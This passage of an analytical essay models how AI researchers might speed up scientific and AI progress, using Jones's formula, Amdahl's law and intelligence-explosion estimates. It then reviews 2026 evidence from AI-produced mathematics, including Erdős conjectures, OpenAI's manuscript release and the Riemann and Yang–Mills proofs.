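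The ratio varies widely between fields. For chip density it is 0.2, so after each doubling the industry needed about 15 percent more researchers to keep up its pace. For corn yields it is 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research one counts, so a doubling would require at least 22 times as many. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, warns that the shortcut behind these numbers can go wrong when the data are noisy, although it worked well in the cases where Bloom and colleagues used it.

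Estimates of λ alone are even less certain. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier studies, most based on patents, that put the exponent on research effort between 0.10 and 0.56, which would mean a great deal of duplication. But large firms may patent a smaller share of their ideas, which would lower these estimates, and errors in measuring research spending also lower them. The calculations below use λ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

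### A hundred times as many researchers

Suppose the number of researchers grew by 4 percent a year for a century, and the ratio of researcher growth to productivity growth is 3.1. Productivity then grew by 4/3.1, or 1.29 percent a year, which multiplied it by 3.6 over the century. Now suppose AI systems, each as good as a human researcher, permanently raise the research workforce to 100 times its present size. How long would the enlarged workforce take to multiply productivity by 3.6 again?

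A workforce a hundred times today's size would quickly match the century's research effort. The workforce was much smaller for most of the century than it is now, so if λ is 1, the century's research equals (1 − e⁻⁴)/0.04, or 24.5 years of work at today's staffing. The larger workforce would finish it in about three months. If λ is 0.5, the century's research equals 43.2 years of work at today's pace, and the larger workforce is only ten times as fast, so it would take 4.3 years.

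Matching the century's percentage growth takes much longer. Jones's formula implies that A^(1 − φ) increases in proportion to the research done. If λ is 1, this quantity rose 54.6-fold over the century, from about 0.02 to 1 with today's value set to 1. Multiplying productivity by 3.6 again would take it from 1 to 54.6. That increase is 54.6 times as large as the last one, so it needs 54.6 times as much research, and the time required rises from three months to 13 years. If λ is 0.5, the quantity rose only 7.4-fold, and the time required rises from 4.3 years to 32.

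| What the enlarged workforce has to match | Time if λ = 1 | Time if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The century's research effort | 3 months | 4.3 years |
| The amount the century added to productivity | 1.1 years | 6.6 years |
| The century's percentage growth in productivity | 13 years | 32 years |

The gap between effort and growth is smaller when λ is lower. In that case, crowding caused more of the past fall in research productivity, and the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly. The next 3.6-fold gain then takes less research effort, but the same crowding makes extra AI researchers less useful.

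Most of the benefit of the enlarged workforce comes early. With λ at 1, it would raise productivity by 68 percent in its first year, but growth would slow to about 2.4 percent a year by the thirteenth. After a hundred years, productivity would be about seven times its starting level with either value of λ, compared with 3.6 times for a human workforce that kept growing by 4 percent a year. The human workforce would catch up after 160 to 180 years. If these parameters apply to the geniuses Byrnes imagines sealing in a data centre, their progress would also be fast at first and then slow down.

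### Faster thinking and more copies

AI developers can use the same hardware to run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies faster, and the two choices have different effects in Jones's formula. Extra copies raise L, so 100 times as many copies multiply the pace of research by 100^λ, or 10 if λ is 0.5. Making every researcher think 100 times faster fits a year of research into less than four days, a hundredfold gain whatever λ is. A fast thinker can use each result in the next step, whereas copies working in parallel can't build on results the others haven't reached yet.

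Speed helps only with the part of research that thinking can hurry. Suppose a project takes five months, of which four go into thinking and one into waiting for cells to grow. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the four months shrink to about a day, but the cells still take a month. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the time is fixed and the rest goes s times faster, then

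overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

With f at 0.2 and s at 100, the speed-up is 1/0.208, or 4.8. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 5, while halving the waiting time would raise it from 4.8 to 9.3. Once thinking is fast, a researcher gains more by designing experiments that need less waiting than by thinking even faster.

Running copies in parallel doesn't shorten the wait for any one experiment, but more experiments can run at once if there are enough laboratories. The best arrangement may therefore be to run several copies, each faster than normal. With λ at 0.5 and a fifth of the time fixed, 100 copies at normal speed produce 10 times as much research as one copy at normal speed, one copy at 100 times the speed produces 4.8 times as much, and ten copies at ten times the speed produce 11.3 times as much.

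Estimates of λ from human history may not apply to copies of one model. Copies tend to think alike, which would lower λ, but a developer can assign them different tasks, which would raise it.

### A century of science in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress into 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would otherwise have made in the next 50 to 100. He assumed millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expected experiments, missing data and human institutions to keep such systems from transforming the world within days.

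Amodei bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on how biology has advanced. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, accounts for much of the field's progress, and that scientists could have made many of these discoveries much earlier. Researchers knew about CRISPR sequences in bacteria from the 1980s but took some 25 years to turn the system into a gene-editing tool. If many such opportunities were missed, more researchers would probably find them sooner.

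Jones's formula gives a rough test of Amodei's forecast. Under the same assumptions as before, a hundredfold workforce would make the next 50 years of progress in 1.6 years if λ is 1, or 8.6 years if λ is 0.5. The next 100 years of progress would take 13 or 32 years, respectively. Making a century of progress in a decade would take about 130 times today's workforce if λ is 1 and about 1,000 times if it is 0.5. The lower end of the forecast is therefore consistent with the historical pace, but the upper end requires either a much larger workforce or a field where the difficulty of finding ideas grows more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

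Waiting is a serious problem in medicine. If the tenfold gain had to come from speed alone, fixed delays could take up no more than a tenth of research time. Many copies working on separate projects can avoid this limit for biology as a whole, but not for a single drug if doctors have to follow patients for five years to learn whether it prevents heart attacks. A forecast for laboratory biology is therefore safer than one for new treatments.

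*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a broader forecast that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, an essay that draws on their work, reports that the total thinking done by AI systems has been growing hundreds of times faster than the total done by people. If that growth continued after AI systems could replace human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

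In Jones's formula, sustained growth in the number of researchers matters more in the long run than a single jump. Suppose the AI research workforce tripled every year, about as fast as the world's AI computing capacity has grown according to figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is a continuous growth rate of 110 percent a year. With a ratio of 3.1, productivity would eventually grow at 35 percent a year, a rate that would match the past century's growth in under four years. In that time the workforce would grow more than fiftyfold, and after a decade it would be 59,000 times its original size. Chip factories and power stations couldn't expand that fast for long, so much of the growth would have to come from running the models more efficiently.

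### When AI research speeds itself up

Better efficiency is one of the things AI research produces. If researchers find a way to run a model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so L increases in proportion to A. With L proportional to A, Jones's formula becomes

new knowledge per year = constant × A^(λ + φ),

and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). Progress speeds up by itself if λ + φ is greater than 1, which is the same as λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1. Writers on the subject call this fraction r. It is the inverse of the earlier ratio, so it is about 0.3 for the American economy and 5 for chip density. The figure for the economy doesn't settle the question, because the relevant r is the one for AI software.

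If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency takes 15 percent longer than the last. If φ is 0.7, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, so if the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into less than four years. Software has physical limits, so nobody expects this literally, but a small difference in φ separates a slowdown from runaway growth.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that runaway growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time for one trip round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If every doubling needs a month-long training run that nobody can shorten, there can be at most one doubling a month, though that would still be extraordinarily fast.

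Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. They argue that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r for AI software at around 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6, so they could not exclude a slowdown. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

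Better software also helps chip designers, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek show that these effects can combine, so two fields that would each slow down alone may accelerate if progress in one raises research productivity in the other. The economic effects take longer because people have to build the factories.

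Cunningham and colleagues use current data to estimate whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration, which they define as speeding up without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much software efficiency responds to research effort, how much AI ability responds to efficiency, and how much research effort responds to AI ability. If the product exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

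For the effect of research on efficiency, they use a value of 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart on the index. Multiplying efficiency by e, or 2.72, adds about 6.5 points, so the product reaches 1 if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 percent (1/6.5).

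They then compare this threshold with recent experience. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, so a fourfold gain means about 9 percent per point. That gives a product of 0.56, well short of 1. Feedback of this strength would still matter, because a 10 percent improvement in software would lead to a further 5.6 percent, then 3.2 percent and so on, for a total of about 23 percent.

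The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software progress is threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent per point instead of 15, and recent experience would exceed it. Other errors could push the result the opposite way. They think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would mean a lower return to it. They still expect the effect of AI ability on research to keep strengthening, since it rose much more between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-1 and GPT-2. METR (2026), which employs two of them, supports the work because it wants to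 know whether AI capabilities are about to grow faster than in the past five years.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

A loop that exceeds the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can improve only one of two steps in training a model. If each step uses half the computation, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total. The other step then limits further progress until AI can improve that too. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

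Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI system that optimises software to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the fruit within its reach, but the farmer can infer little from that about how soon it will get to the top of the tree. They wrote the paper because several prominent researchers thought AI agents were making real contributions to AI research, but only easy ones.

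AI researchers also have to wait for chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other work that the public never used. If good ideas need large experiments, 100 times as many researchers with the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. Some new training methods also help only in larger models, so better software may be of little use without more chips. A company can reduce the wait by having AI researchers choose experiments more carefully, but nobody has measured by how much. A study that tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for chips was inconclusive.

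The acceleration could also be confined to a few kinds of task. Because AI systems improve fastest where a checker can score the result, Cunningham and colleagues think AI might speed up its own development without speeding up science or the economy as a whole. Mathematics and computational chemistry might advance rapidly while fields with results that are harder to check hardly change. But an AI system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn continuously from experience, which would help in many fields.

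Forecasts of when AI could do all AI research vary. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he believed people alive now would see it, though he was reluctant to believe this because the implications were so large. He put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. In a survey published in August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that effective computing power, the combined effect of chips and better software, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The experts gave it a 20 percent chance and the forecasters 8 percent.

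In September 2026 a group that included Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper on the pace of AI development. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations estimate when L, just one quantity in Jones's formula, might jump. They give little information about φ or about how much of the work has to wait.

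### Why some expect much less

Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, doubt that research will be the main route to rapid growth. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that formal research explains only a modest part of past productivity growth. They also think a research job involves much more than reasoning, including handling equipment and coordinating with other people. They expect the gains to come from using AI throughout the economy, because a system that could do all of that could do most other jobs too. They are not sceptical of very fast growth itself. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier argued that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make the economy grow explosively, by adding workers as quickly as factories can build machines.

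Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that each stage between an invention and its effects has its own speed limit, and they expect the effects of AI to take decades. Companies had to test self-driving cars on public roads for years, because some failures appear only in real traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that much useful knowledge exists only in organisations and comes from doing the work, so a system can't acquire it by thinking. In terms of Amdahl's law, they believe the fixed fraction is large and greater intelligence does little to reduce it. Amodei believes intelligence can get round many of the delays. One test would be to measure how much time researchers spend waiting in fields where AI has already sped up the thinking.

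Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 2014 that designing minds may become harder so quickly that improvement dies out. If the difficulty rises with the square of the mind's intelligence, a mind twice as capable as its designers could build one only 1.4 times as capable as the designers (the square root of 2), or 70 percent as capable as itself. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, it could build one as capable as itself. Naam chose the square as an illustration, and nobody knows the true rate. In September 2026, he argued that there was still no visible intelligence explosion, partly because he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

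Charles Jones accepts that AI abilities will continue to grow rapidly, but he expects the economy to respond slowly. He thinks of production as a chain whose weak links are the tasks that everything else depends on. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices (a standard calculation) very quickly while people still have to decide which matrices to invert and which hypotheses to test. Growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's work.

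Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks, so automation has raised growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But Amdahl's law applies to spending as well as time, so a task that becomes almost free adds little once other tasks are scarce. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and if the weakest links limit output, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer (1/0.98).

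The calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves out what free software would do for research. Jones and Tonetti include research in their larger model, where discoveries also depend on weak links. In their fastest case, every task that machines perform improves as quickly as computer chips have, and economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. In a reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks AI will automate tasks earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Even 13 percent would be several times faster than the United States has grown in any recent decade. At that rate, the economy would grow 3.6-fold in a little over ten years, as much as productivity grew in the century of the worked example.

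## What AI systems doing research have added so far

Every forecast of faster discovery through AI depends on AI systems being able to do research. By late 2026 most of the evidence on this came from mathematics, where they had begun to settle well-known open problems. Besides solving problems that others have posed, researchers have to think of questions worth answering and build lines of work in which each result depends on earlier ones. There is much less evidence that AI systems can do these other two things.

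### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, where 652 of the 1,217 entries were still unsolved in August 2026.

AI companies like to show off their models on Erdős problems, and they have not always been careful. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant he didn't know of a solution.

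In 2026 AI models solved Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, but a list of successes is hard to interpret. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a lecture that year that companies announce their successes but not their failures. They also often leave out what the work cost, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. He picked those he thought hardest and most interesting, and included only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics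 papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

Epoch tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the conjectures. It solved two. One is about networks of points joined by links. A network is bipartite if two colours are enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite networks in which one can make any finite part bipartite by removing a few links. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with the size of the part. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if the number grows slowly enough. It also proved a conjecture about prime factors.

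The score of 2 out of 68 may understate what the model could do, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not contain.

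### What extra attempts achieved

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts at most of the conjectures, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, including the main test, Astra solved five of the 68.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (coloured networks) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
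| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed the first conjecture in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. With n numbers, doubling each time makes the largest number half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that reduce this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős thought the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can fall below any fraction if n is large enough, although its proof doesn't establish how large n must be.

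The extra attempts raised total spending from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, so about 11 times the spending led to 2.5 times as many solved conjectures. If the number solved grows with spending to the power λ, as research output does in Jones's formula, then λ is about 0.38 (ln 2.5 / ln 11), which is within the range that patent studies suggest. But five solutions are too few for a reliable estimate, and Epoch varied the budgets and the set-up between attempts. Returns also fell both because some attempts duplicated others and because the conjectures left after the main test were harder, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

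The 14 successes in the table cover only five conjectures, so nine of them added no new solution to the list. However, successes on the same conjecture did not always use the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believed that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of conjecture 126 also used three. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same.

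A better model may help more than extra attempts by an old one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a newer, unreleased OpenAI model. Astra had made at least two full attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it failed to solve, so it must have failed more than once on at least five of the 12 newly solved ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer model did not have to work within Epoch's limits.

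### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by that newer model. OpenAI had tested the model on about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 separate results, which is a success rate of about 9 percent if all are correct. OpenAI claimed 63 percent of these results solved the whole problem and 27 percent solved special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

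Spreading attempts over thousands of separate problems avoids most of the duplication in Epoch's repeated attempts. If a model has a 9 percent chance of solving each problem, giving it twice as many problems doubles the number of solutions, provided that the new problems are no harder. Output can therefore rise in proportion to the number of agents. Nobody can check whether OpenAI's output did, because the company has not published the problems that its model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to release them.

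People can't check proofs as fast as AI systems produce them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after publishing them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one contained a sign error that invalidated a construction the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. The three withdrawn manuscripts are a small example of Byrnes's worry that AI systems will build new mistakes on old ones, although someone caught this error quickly.

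By then, 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (about 42 percent) had a main result with a Lean proof, according to OpenAI figures in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the others would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof.

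The quality of the writing also varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he read cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers had. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results in a set of ten that OpenAI released in August used other mathematicians' recent ideas without properly citing them.

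Reviews by AI systems can miss serious errors in AI-written proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's own review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, a mathematician had GPT-6 Pro draft a proof and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, review it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro corrected the error, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three times and found no problems, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the proof. ChatGPT and Codex come from the same company as GPT-6 Pro, so they may well have shared its blind spots.

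### What a Lean proof leaves to people

Lean checks a proof only against its formal statement, so a valid Lean proof may not match the paper that accompanies it. This happened with OpenAI's most controversial result, announced in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Mathematicians want to know whether solutions to these equations can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI claimed to have settled a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the published paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

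Authorship of the result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. As with Claude's enzyme discovery, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work the model did on its own.

Two months later, on 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be, and many other theorems depend on it. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library,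 certified the proof a day later. They ran several independent proof-checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To qualify, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, win general acceptance among mathematicians, and then wait at least two years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. These rules suit proofs that people can read, but Alpöge published no readable version because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

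### Proofs that nobody fully understands

A result can be useful before anyone understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his research by removing some technical difficulties. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, he also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which nobody had yet finished checking. He was in much the same position as cooks who prepare bitter manioc without knowing what each step does. A mathematician can safely cite a theorem that has been verified in Lean, but would need to understand the argument to adapt it to a different problem.

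People have begun to extract ideas from these proofs. While trying to follow Astra's disproof of conjecture 1, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this more natural. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examines 38 groups of results from the October release for new, reusable lemmas and methods, and tries to separate them from existing techniques. Xie does not certify that the proofs are correct.

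The clearest case of people turning an AI proof into shared knowledge is the unit-distance problem. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that beat the grid by a factor that grows as a power of n. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper that explains the argument and why it matters. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had led to solutions of other important problems.

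### Continuing what people had started

The most famous AI results of 2026 continued work that people had begun decades earlier. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem and accepted it on 10 November, but admitted they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

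Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thought Balaban's programme was very complex but saw no clear obstacle in it. "If there had been ten Balabans", he said, mathematicians would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the field lacked people willing to carry out a very long argument, and AI systems supplied the missing labour. Amodei's forecast for biology depends on many opportunities of this kind. Witten thinks the second part of the Yang–Mills problem, whether the theory rules out particles without mass, is much further off because nobody has left a comparable programme to complete.

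Alpöge's proof also started from human work. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

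This doesn't make the results less original than human ones, since mathematicians nearly always build on earlier work. But it was Alpöge who chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and kept to it. The manuscripts in the October release that shared a faulty construction show that OpenAI's model can build one result on another. Neither case shows an AI system choosing a line of work and pursuing it for months without a person deciding what to try next.

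### Who chose the questions

Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, but Epoch's test left out the choice of questions, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should state is often much harder than proving them.

The October release may include some questions that the model generated. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions in the release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had come up with them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, nobody knows yet whether the model's questions are good. Leech and colleagues note that the apparent proofs include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems compiled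 that ranking. Specialists could test whether the model generates good questions by rating them alongside questions from people, without knowing which were which.

Willingness to doubt expert opinion seems to help. Astra's disproofs of two Erdős conjectures and the unit-distance result all contradicted what Erdős or most specialists believed. OpenAI also claimed in October to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. People who are confident that a conjecture is true may spend little time looking for counterexamples, while a developer can assign as many copies of a model to disproving it as to proving it. But counterexamples were only 21 percent of the October results, so finding them can't be the models' main advantage.

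### Research on AI itself

AI systems have also improved the technology they run on, in tasks with a clear score. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, a second program measures the effect, and the system builds on the best versions. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which dated from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models run 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by about 1 percent. People chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored the answers.

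The companies' broader claims rest on their own measurements. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can complete well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. Neither measure shows how much faster the companies make discoveries because of AI.

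An independent trial had less favourable results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may favour their own approach. Still, the agents could not use Lean to check whether they had succeeded, and they had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question.
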